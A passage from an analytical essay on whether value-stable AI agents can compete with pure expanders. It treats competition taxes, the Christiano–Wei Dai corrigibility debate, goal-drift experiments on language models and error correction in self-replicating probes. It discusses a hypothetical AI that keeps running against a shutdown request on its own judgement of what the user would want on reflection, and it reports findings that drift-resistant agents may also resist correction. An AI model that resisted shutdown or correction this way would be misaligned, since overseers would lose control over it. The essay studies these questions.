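| 10 e-foldings | about 590 years | 14 years | 63% |
| 30.6 e-foldings (the Sun's whole output) | about 1,800 years | 44 years | 95% |

At present growth rates, the tax would stay below 10% even if the world took half a century to build efficient value-stable agents. The danger is that AI speeds up growth before anybody knows how to keep an AI's goals fixed. A four-year delay would then do more damage than a century's delay at present growth rates.

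The table may be too optimistic because an inefficient competitor can go bankrupt instead of just growing more slowly. If rivals cut their prices until profits are 5% of costs, a company with costs 10% higher loses money on everything it sells. But the hospital builder could keep its wealth without running a company, by lending its money to more efficient businesses and collecting the returns, whatever those businesses' goals are. It would then depend on courts, or something like them, to make the borrowers pay, and on keeping its own goal stable in the meantime.

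### Values and planning as substitutes

In a 2025 forum discussion, someone asked whether competition among AI systems would ultimately select only for caring about long-run power. One writer answered that an agent can succeed either by having adaptive values, meaning it directly wants things that help it grow, or by planning well enough to pursue those things as a means to something else. More of one can make up for less of the other, but agents that have too little of both lose out.

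An agent can succeed by loving money for its own sake or, like the hospital builder, by planning ahead. An agent that wants hospitals but does not plan gives its income to the nearest hospital and falls behind. Competition therefore works against a love of hospitals only in agents that cannot wait.

The writer expects, without much confidence, that the earliest AI systems will be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people are. Selection would then act mostly on their values at first, and later more on strategic rationality, meaning patience and consistent choices under uncertainty. The writer expects competition to erode less of any slight care these systems have for humans if fewer generations pass before strong, patient planners appear.

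The number of generations before AI systems become patient planners can matter a great deal. Suppose that systems that care about people and systems that do not start in equal numbers, but the caring ones leave 5% fewer successors per generation. After ten generations there are 60% as many caring systems as uncaring ones, and after fifty there are 8% as many. If both kinds then become patient planners, the caring systems can put off acting on their concern. The ratio then stops falling but does not recover, because waiting only lets the caring systems keep pace.

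A company that released two models a year would get through ten generations in five years. But developers choose what to train each model to do, so they can put back a value that the previous model lost. This is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and the result depends on what developers and their customers want. Natural selection becomes a bigger threat once AI systems design their own successors or control wealth for their own ends. Until then, a person who replaces a caring AI with an indifferent but more efficient one still has her own values and owns what the new one earns.

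### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

If people keep control during this early period, their errors put them at a competitive disadvantage. This was Wei Dai's main objection to the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano's idea that people can match whatever strategy an AI with unwanted goals uses to gain influence. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they keep users informed and in control, and let people correct them or shut them down. Wei Dai replied that users make many mistakes an ideal strategist would not. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands what its user ultimately wants and plans for that directly. It will do worse still if AI systems with other goals can exploit the mistakes.

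Suppose a user has heard that car companies are profitable and tells an AI to start one. If rockets would be more profitable, an obedient AI falls further behind its competitors with every car it builds. Christiano answered that he had in mind something more like an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of it, or to acquire influence that the user can later use for any purpose. An AI with that instruction could choose rockets. It would also learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of what is worth acquiring would reflect everything that rival systems know.

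Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the approach looked safe under a narrow reading of "short-term preferences" and competitive under a broad one, because the term was vague. Christiano said that the narrow designs were a step in training, not the AI people would finally deploy. He cared about the preferences a user would have on reflection, because users may not be able to tell for themselves whether they are in control.

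That answer makes the AI more competitive but less obviously obedient. One participant asked what would happen if a user tried to switch the AI off but the AI believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that the AI must also interpret "shut down" and "remain in control" as the user would on reflection. This is consistent, but it relies heavily on the AI's judgement when the user doubts that judgement.

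Christiano's answer deals fairly well with bad business plans, but it helps less when users are mistaken about when to spend or what to want. A user who insists on spending early will have less wealth later, however well the AI invests the rest. Even if her errors only halve her wealth's growth rate for the time a rival's wealth takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), she ends up with 61% as much as a rival who started with the same amount. And as long as users can correct an AI's goal, the goal can change whenever the users change. Locking the goal in sooner prevents that but makes any error in it permanent. People who want time to reflect on their values therefore have a reason to delay, but delaying exposes those values to competition.

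### What could hold competition back

A pause in competition would make this delay safer, and Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what could provide one. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

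Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. If technology eventually stops changing, whatever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want, which is the danger of building value-stable agents too late. Even if someone later gained the power to stop competition and choose the future, they would choose according to values it had already altered.

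In principle, he argues, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an economic or military advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed this themselves, and it prevented overfishing.
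- A strong advantage for defenders would let each community ignore competitive pressure and live as it liked.

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. If such a future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. For example, if each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the ones before it have failed, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To bring this minimum below 1%, each condition would need a chance of nearly 80%. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but he argues that only someone confident about at least one of the conditions can dismiss the possibility.

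Assadi also considers reasons for complacency. Modern countries survive despite many practices that seem to hold them back, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suggests that technology changes too fast for selection to finish. By the time one way of organising a society begins to win, new inventions have changed what it takes to win. If technological change slows down, selection will have more time. AI complicates this because it could speed up both the inventions and the competition among those who use them.

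Assadi describes stable AI goals as a way for humanity to choose its future. AI systems could do most of the work, make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. Unlike human rulers, they need not age or die, and if their goals drifted, someone might be able to reset them to an earlier state. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had once decided what goals to give the systems. That group could be very small, so a future could meet this condition even if most people would hate it.

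The argument for expanding first and spending later suggests another way out, in which competition continues but no longer changes how values are distributed. Value-stable agents would divide the universe roughly according to what each started with. Assadi counts a compromise among the dominant actors as a chosen future, so this division might qualify if those actors would have accepted it beforehand. But this can happen only after someone has built efficient value-stable agents. Until then, values that competition disfavours still need one of Assadi's three conditions, or luck.

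People may not need a world government for long. Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life. That is a serious problem if competition then resumes among agents whose values can change. But if the government lasted long enough for people to build and test value-stable agents, its later collapse would do much less harm to their values. A twenty-year treaty might be enough, which is much less to hope for than a permanent world government. The parties would still have to trust one another to keep it, and Assadi identifies the lack of any way to bind sovereign states as a major reason rational governments fail to reach agreements.

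### How well present AI agents hold a goal

Experiments on language models give some idea of how far engineers are from making AI goals stable. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded stocks quarter by quarter while news articles and emails pushed it towards the opposite goal. No message directly ordered a change of goal, but a model told to minimise emissions might read, for example, that its rivals were making more money.

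The researchers compared each run with one in which the model was under no pressure. If a model put 80% of its available money into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had the highest of these scores, so capability alone did little to prevent drift. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one greatly reduced drift.

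Another of their tests resembles the hospital builder's plan. The instructions told the model to make money first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched back to reducing emissions almost perfectly after 64 quarters of making money, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The researchers then added outside pressure to the test and asked the models at the end what their goal was. GPT-4o mini named something close to profit in a large majority of runs.

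The models failed more often at undoing old decisions than at making the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the polluting ones it already owned. An agent that planned to expand first and spend later could fail in the same way, by starting to build hospitals with its new income but never selling its factories.

Arike and colleagues tested what caused the drift by changing what the models had read. When they replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they replaced the model's own past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that the models were copying patterns in their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically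 significant. If this explanation is right, acting like a pure expander for a long time could itself make an agent more likely to keep doing so.

Newer models drift much less under direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same simulation to test GPT-4o mini and several models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o mini drifted more than trivially over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit.

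The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it drifted from its goal, and gave its full record to a newer model whose instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 mini consistently followed the original goal. In a harder test, GPT-4o mini should have ended a temporary phase after 32 quarters, and the new model replaced it ten quarters after that point. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within another ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept old stocks that they should have sold.

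This matters for a line of successors because each agent may start from the work of the one before it. In these tests, the written goal reached the new model intact, but the new model often continued the old model's behaviour instead. Storing a goal perfectly is not enough, because the agent also has to act on it. The problem was milder in a simulated emergency room, where models were instructed to put insured patients first but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models there returned to the instructed goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this was mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

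Their results also show that these tests measure obedience to current instructions, which is not quite the same as stability. In one experiment, they secretly changed the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, which counted as drift, but a value-stable agent that truly wanted profit would have done the same. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift better might also resist correction, so keeping goals stable could make Wei Dai's problem worse.

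Neither study tested agents designed to keep their goals. The models were given goals in their instructions, and Arike and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to goals that a model acquires in training. The agents also had no separate program to compare each trade with the original instructions, and nobody reset them when they began to drift. Their poor scores are therefore weak evidence of the best that engineers could do. The scores do make it less likely that building useful agents will also produce stable goals, although the gains between the two studies suggest that ordinary commercial progress helps.

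Good scores are also weaker evidence of stable goals than they seem. After the switch to low emissions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought too few of the right stocks in 240 runs. Even if those runs were independent, that result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.2% a run, and at that rate an agent would have only about a 30% chance of getting through 100 similar tasks without drifting. Each run also offered a choice between two goals, with a fairly clear right answer. An agent that had to wait a thousand years would face many choices without a clear right answer, including some its designers never imagined.

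## Whether copies can keep the same goals

An agent that spreads to other stars has to copy itself into many machines. The hospital builder's plan works only if the last copy still has the goal of building hospitals. Shulman expected meaningful changes to be far rarer in software than in living things, and simple arithmetic supports him on changes that occur in storage.

Software can copy a goal exactly because it stores the goal as ones and zeros. When someone makes photocopies of photocopies, the lines blur a little more each time because the machine also copies the earlier blur. A stored bit has only two possible values, so a computer that holds several copies of a file can compare them bit by bit, find any bit that differs from the rest and restore the original exactly. This keeps errors from building up from one copy to the next.

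### Voting among several versions

Suppose the builder's goal fills a file of 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, enough for about 60 million pages of plain text. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being copied wrong, a single copy would contain about a million errors. To correct these, the probe makes several copies independently and gives each bit the value most of them have.

With 5 versions, a bit comes out wrong only if at least 3 of them are wrong at that place. There are 10 ways to choose 3 versions out of 5:

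chance of a wrong bit ≈ 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

Since the file has 10¹² bits, the chance of any error in it is about 10⁻⁵ per copying. With 13 versions, 7 have to fail at the same place, and there are 1,716 ways to choose them:

chance of a faulty file ≈ 10¹² × 1,716 × (10⁻⁶)⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷

The table applies this to an expansion that makes 4 × 10²⁰ copies, enough for one at every star in four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each.

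| Versions | Chance of a faulty file per copying | Expected faults in the whole expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically certain | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 95% | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 14 billion |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 50,000 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻²² | 0.2 |
| 13 | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Each extra pair of versions adds the same amount of storage but cuts the chance of a fault by a factor of nearly 300,000. With 13 versions, one would expect less than one faulty file in a million such expansions. They would take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if errors were a thousand times more common, 31 versions would give about the same protection.

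The protection from voting depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose that once in a trillion copyings, a bug in the copying program alters all 13 versions in the same way, so that the vote is unanimous but wrong. The expansion would produce about 400 million faulty copies, and extra versions would not prevent any of them. To expect fewer than one, the builder would need shared faults to be rarer than 1 in 4 × 10²⁰. No test before launch could show this directly, because the testers would have to make about that many copies. The builder could use different hardware and separately written programs for different versions, but separate teams of programmers sometimes make the same mistake.

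Deliberate tampering is worse, because an intruder who can rewrite 7 of the 13 versions wins every vote. A checksum, which is a short number calculated from the whole file, gives some protection. A probe could refuse to start unless the checksum matched its records, and random damage would almost never pass this test. But an intruder might also change the recorded number or the program that checks it.

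### Backups, panels and resets

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a later edition. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It addresses what would be feasible and mostly leaves open whether anyone would do it.

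Finnveden and colleagues point to codes that store data more efficiently than repetition does. Under certain assumptions about how errors occur, a long enough message can be stored with as low a chance of error as desired, using only a small constant multiple of its own length. Calculations need protection too, because an error in one step can spoil every later step. A computer can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The redundancy this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10²⁰ steps to 10⁴⁰ doubles it.

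The goal also has to survive the long wait before the builder spends anything. Finnveden worked through an example using ordinary computer memory, where a given bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. If the computer keeps three copies of the data and resets each bit to the majority value once a day, a petabyte (8,000 times the size of the builder's file) would still pick up a million or more errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

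No code can protect a computer from a meteor, so Finnveden and colleagues would also keep copies in many distant places and immediately replace any that were destroyed. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster on any day, and a replacement takes one day. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all five on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%.

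Their other safeguards deal with AI systems that change while they work. Many systems with slightly different histories could judge the same question separately and take a majority vote, which would remove random drift. Supervisors who had seen less of the evidence could check the results. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each and have them debate it. It could also return routine workers to a well-tested earlier state as often as their work allowed.

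Finnveden and colleagues think the case for preserving information is solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and then keep them while learning, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. The institution would still face outside threats from worldwide catastrophes, deliberate attacks, alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

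Only part of this helps an agent in a race, because the institution they describe already dominates the world. That institution can get by with inefficient AI because it can forbid anyone to use a better kind, and it can halt technological progress if new ideas threaten its values. If the hospital builder stopped inventing, its rivals would overtake it. The builder can still use the storage methods, which require few resources, but panels and resets take thinking time that a pure expander could put into growth.

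### Probes that wear out and probes that eat each other

Some writers on self-replicating probes expect copies to go wrong despite all this. They are trying to explain the Fermi paradox, which is that nobody has seen signs of aliens even though one civilisation's probes could have filled the galaxy in a small fraction of its age.

Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, proposes that self-replicating probes break down through an error catastrophe, a runaway build-up of errors. He takes the idea from cells, where ribosomes build the parts of new ribosomes. The error rate settles at a stable level if the ribosomes are accurate enough, but below a critical accuracy each generation builds a worse one until the process collapses.

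In Kowald's simple model of probes, each generation works 95% as well as its parent:

quality after n generations = 0.95ⁿ

As quality falls, a probe takes longer to build its successors, and below 10% it cannot build any. Kowald assumes that stars are 5 light years apart and that probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They stop after 45 generations, about 225 light years from home.

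The breakdown Kowald describes needs no error in the software, so voting on stored bits would not prevent it. A slightly inaccurate machine cuts a slightly inaccurate part, which goes into the next machine. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) says that error-correcting codes would eliminate this breakdown, but those codes cannot correct the dimensions of a part. Its other suggestion, precise measurement and calibration, is a better answer. A probe could check its parts against something that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, so that errors would not build up from one generation to the next.

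Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that they would not want to, because less accurate probes replicate faster and mortal builders care most about results within their own lifetimes. This is a reasonable guess about impatient builders, but not about agents that plan for billions of years. In his model, crossing the 100,000 light years of the galaxy would take 20,000 generations, so each generation could lose no more than about 0.01% of its quality, instead of 5%. A pure expander would need the same accuracy to get that far, so this requirement would put agents with other values at almost no disadvantage.

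The same applies to the objections in Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). The metallurgist suspects that probes cannot make all their own parts from raw rock and asks what material could survive a journey of 10,000 years. If no material can, the competition to expand ends early for everyone.

Some copies might also attack the others. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tests a suggestion by Chyba and Hand that mutant probes might become predators and break up other probes for parts, since this could be the easiest way to get materials. He models 500 stars, each able to support up to 20,000 ordinary probes in his main runs. Ordinary probes multiply until they run short of resources or predators break them up, predators multiply by using their parts, and both kinds travel between neighbouring stars.

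The numbers of predators and ordinary probes swing up and down at first and then, in the simplest runs, settle. In Forgan's equations for a single star, predators increase when there are more than 1,000 ordinary probes and decline when there are fewer, so about 1,000 survive alongside some 430 predators. Forgan concludes that predators do not solve the Fermi paradox, because plenty of probes would be left for someone to notice. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises some of his assumptions but reaches the same conclusion.

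This is much less comforting for an agent that wants to keep its share of resources, because a population of 1,000 where 20,000 could have lived is a loss of 95%. Error correction might prevent that loss, because Forgan starts with predators already present and never calculates how likely a mutation is to produce them. If predators arise only from damaged files, 13 versions would make them extremely unlikely, but would not protect against predators that a rival built on purpose.

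### How far a faulty copy could spread

A faulty copy passes its fault on to its descendants, but this hardly matters if faulty copies grow no faster than sound ones. Going from one copy to 4 × 10²⁰ takes about 47 e-foldings, so a typical final copy is the product of about 47 successive copyings. With 5 versions, the chance that any of those went wrong is about 47 × 10⁻⁵, so the builder loses only 0.05% of its final holdings, despite 4 × 10¹⁵ separate faults.

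Selection changes this completely. Suppose a faulty copy grows twice as fast as a sound one. When the sound copies multiply by some factor, the faulty copy's descendants multiply by the square of that factor. If the fault arises among the first 20 billion copies, which is the square root of 4 × 10²⁰, those descendants therefore have time to become as numerous as all the sound copies combined. With 5 versions, the first faulty copy would probably arise after about 100,000 copies, and its descendants would end up with nearly everything.

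The next table shows how rare faults must be to keep the builder's average loss at about 1%.

| How fast faulty copies grow | Highest tolerable chance of a fault per copying | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as sound copies | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| 10% faster | 10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| 50% faster | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 |
| Twice as fast | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 |
| So fast that a single one would take over | 2.5 × 10⁻²³ | 13 |

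The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. During the race, a sound copy already grows almost as fast as it can, and random damage is far more likely to cripple it than to improve it. A faulty copy could gain mainly by dropping whatever the builder does besides growing, such as checking its files or refusing to rob its neighbours. If these activities take 1% of the builder's growth, the faulty copy gains about 1%. Bigger advantages would require something like eating other probes. A fault might also disable error correction, and later copies would then vary and compete much as living things do.

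*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) compares a probe that has lost its original goals to a cancer cell. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, uses the same comparison to argue that the danger is small. He reasons that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body has about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Even if engineers did no better than evolution, the risk of such a probe arising in the galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer.

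But 4 × 10²⁰ copyings are as many as the cell divisions in 40,000 human lifetimes, and 40,000 people would get thousands of cancers. At that scale, the plan's safety depends on engineers doing much better than evolution did. Wiley expects them to, and repeats the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that designers could prevent any mutated probe from ever working, perhaps with a simple checksum. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* adds a limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how many times many human cells can divide. This would stop a faulty line of probes unless the fault had damaged the generation counter. A limit of 69 doublings would allow more than 4 × 10²⁰ copies, but reaching distant galaxies in short hops would take many more generations.

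Wiley also doubts that predators could catch the probes at the frontier, because those probes move outwards at top speed in every direction and a predator has to stop and replicate too. That protects the frontier but does little for the settled systems behind it, where the builder's hospitals would eventually be.

The builder's copies could also police one another. Let ε be the chance of a fault per copying and s the faulty copies' extra growth (0.1 if they grow 10% faster). Let d be the rate at which neighbours catch each faulty copy, so that d = 1 means it lasts one e-folding of the builder's growth on average. If d is greater than s, the proportion settles at:

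faulty copies ÷ sound copies = ε ÷ (d − s)

Suppose the builder's industry grows by 10% a year, so that an e-folding (growth by a factor of about 2.7) takes ten years, and faulty copies grow twice as fast. Neighbours must catch each faulty copy within ten years on average to stop the faulty share from growing, and within five years to make an existing group of faulty copies die out. If they catch them within five years on average, there is one faulty copy for every 100,000 sound ones, even with only 5 stored versions. Without policing, faulty copies would have taken over almost everything.

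### When the copy learns

A probe could keep its goal file intact and still stop building hospitals. The file has an effect only when some system reads it and works out what it requires, and that system has to learn. Suppose it learns that inspectors' reports are a quick way to tell whether a hospital works. After relying on them for centuries, it might start aiming for good reports and neglecting the wards. The language models in the investment-fund experiments also drifted while their written goals stayed the same.

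Finnveden and colleagues suggest that designers might separate an AI's goals from the rest of its thinking, so that learning would not change those goals. But they note that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems do the same, new experiences could sometimes change their goals.

Voting helps less with this than with storage. Suppose that fresh copies of the original AI judge a new situation, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting it wrong. A majority of 13 would be wrong only about 0.01% of the time. But if 1% of situations mislead every copy in the same way, the panel will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however many copies vote. Copies of one mind are especially likely to share a weakness. Describing the situation to them in different ways would help only if the mistake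 depended on the description.

Panels also use more resources than storage does. If the builder sends one decision in a thousand to a panel of 13, and each member thinks about it as long as the builder would have, total thinking rises by 1.3%. Over the race to the Sun's output, this is a tax of about 4% if thinking is a tenth of what limits growth, and about a third if thinking is all that limits it. The builder could avoid most of this tax by consulting the originals only about decisions that it cannot easily reverse, but it would have to recognise those decisions.

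Selection can act on learned differences just as it acts on copying errors. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about computer viruses. They argue that error correction would remove the copying errors that let biological diseases evolve, but AI systems would still differ because they had different experiences. Suppose that learning changes the goals of one new copy in a thousand and lets that copy grow 10% faster. After 47 e-foldings, the changed copies would hold about half of everything, however many versions of the goal file each probe carried. If neighbours caught each changed copy within one e-folding on average, the changed copies would hold only about 0.1%.

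That kind of policing is much easier on a crowded planet than at a new star. In Kowald's model, the nearest neighbour is 5 light years away and takes 500 years to arrive, about as long as a probe needs to build its first successor. The builder could send probes in groups, but they would reach fewer stars at first. A lone probe would have only its stored originals to check it, and they could help only if it still chose to wake them.

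## What differences in travel speed are worth

While industry grows exponentially, an agent that grows 1% more slowly falls further behind with every e-folding, and has lost 26% by the time industry uses the Sun's whole output. Distance eventually ends exponential growth, because an agent that has filled its own neighbourhood has to travel to new resources, and nothing travels faster than light.

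The volume an agent can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so an agent alone in space that travels 1% more slowly reaches about 3% fewer galaxies. If it has a rival, it can lose anything from almost nothing to almost everything, depending mainly on how far apart the two started.

### The price of speed near the limit

The speed of light makes it expensive for a pure expander to pull ahead. Launching a probe of mass m at speed v takes this much energy:

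kinetic energy = (γ − 1) × mc², where γ = 1 ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light, and γ grows without limit as v approaches c.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of mc² |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 21 |
| 99.99% | 70 |

A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 3.5 times the energy of one travelling at 99%, but is only 0.9% faster. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and adds only 0.09% to the speed. Doubling a probe's energy makes it about 41% faster if it is travelling at a tenth of light speed, but only 0.7% faster if it is travelling at 99%.

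### How many galaxies each speed can reach

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to send probes from one solar system to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. A fixed launcher, powered by solar collectors around the Sun, accelerates the probe. But the probe has to slow itself down when it arrives, so most of its mass is a braking rocket, and the type of rocket limits how fast it can travel.

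| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Furthest galaxies within reach | Number within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

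The last column assumes that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and that the launcher loses half of that. It allows for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where a smaller speck of dust would be enough to destroy a probe. With a 500-tonne replicator instead of a 30-gram one, the fusion-powered plan would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

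Going from 50% to 99% of light speed nearly doubles a probe's speed but lets it reach 36 times as many galaxies. The light-speed limit therefore keeps differences in reach small only between probes that already travel close to it. An agent whose goals somehow left it with fission rockets while its rival had antimatter rockets would reach far fewer galaxies.

Part of the gap exists because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a probe launched at half of light speed would get 86% further if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. If every probe kept its launch speed throughout, the fastest would reach about 8 times as many galaxies as the slowest, rather than 36 times as many.

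Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, more than Armstrong and Sandberg count, partly because they include only bright galaxies. The expansion of space carries about 3 galaxies out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

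These limits depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to how far probes could go, and Shulman's argument from a limited race would fail.

### Four days late after 10 billion light-years

Shulman guessed that carrying an extra goal would slow a probe by about one part in a trillion. We can roughly check this with figures from Armstrong and Sandberg, who report that DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, thirteen versions of the hospital builder's 125-gigabyte goal file would weigh about 14 billionths of a gram, adding 5 parts in 10 billion to the mass of a 30-gram replicator. The braking fuel would grow in the same proportion. This probe would travel 8 parts in a trillion more slowly than a rival's probe launched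 with the same energy at 99% of light speed.

Carrying only one version would reduce the penalty to 0.6 parts in a trillion. Denser storage would also reduce it. The densest kind that Armstrong and Sandberg consider is a diamond that records ones and zeros with two types of carbon atom. With that storage, even 13 versions would slow the probe by only 0.15 parts in a trillion. Shulman's guess therefore seems about right for a very light probe but far too high for a heavy one.

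Over 10 billion light-years, a penalty of one part in a trillion makes the builder's probe less than four days late. That sounds harmless, but if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, four days is enough to lose it. The builder needs a head start, which it gets in directions where its home is closer to the target than its rival's home is. Directly away from the rival, the faster front catches the slower one after this distance:

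overtaking distance = head start ÷ speed penalty

For rivals that start 10 light-years apart, this distance is 10 ÷ 10⁻¹² = 10¹³ light-years, about 600 times as far as anything can travel. It falls to about 10⁸ light-years for rivals one light-hour apart in the same solar system, and to about 1,300 light-years, well inside the Milky Way, for rivals on opposite sides of the Earth.

In other directions the builder's head start is smaller, so it loses some galaxies long before the faster front has gone all the way round its territory. Let p be the speed penalty, R the reachable distance of 16.5 billion light-years and d the distance between the two homes. If both sides launch at the same time, close to light speed, and d is much smaller than R, then:

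builder's share of the galaxies = ½ × (1 − ¾ × pR/d)

This formula holds when pR is at most d. For larger pR, the builder's share falls with the cube of d/(pR). The table shows the resulting tax, ignoring chance and fighting.

| Distance between the two homes | Penalty of one part in a trillion | Penalty of one part in a billion | Penalty of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
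| 10 light-years | 0.25% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | Negligible | 0.001% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 billion light-years | Negligible | Negligible | About 22% |

Shulman's conclusion holds for two neighbouring civilisations like the ones he describes, but with less room for error than it first seems. The builder's tax is 0.25% if the penalty is a trillionth, 2% if it is 8 trillionths and 97% if it is a billionth. For civilisations in different galaxies, the tax would be only about 1% even if the penalty were a millionth.

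AI systems that people make are more likely to start on the same planet or around the same star. In that case, the builder would lose nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies even though its penalty is small. It would keep fewer than a thousand if its rival started one light-hour away and everything else went exactly to plan.

### Rivals that leave from the same star

Launches would not be perfectly precise. Suppose each side can control a probe's launch energy to within about one part in a million. Speeds would then vary by about 17 parts in a billion, and arrival times by about 170 years over 10 billion light-years. A four-day lag would almost never change who arrived first, so the builder's tax would be less than 0.01%. The lag would matter only if both launchers were accurate to about one part in 20 billion. The builder could also make up for the extra weight by giving each probe 6 parts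 in 100 billion more energy.

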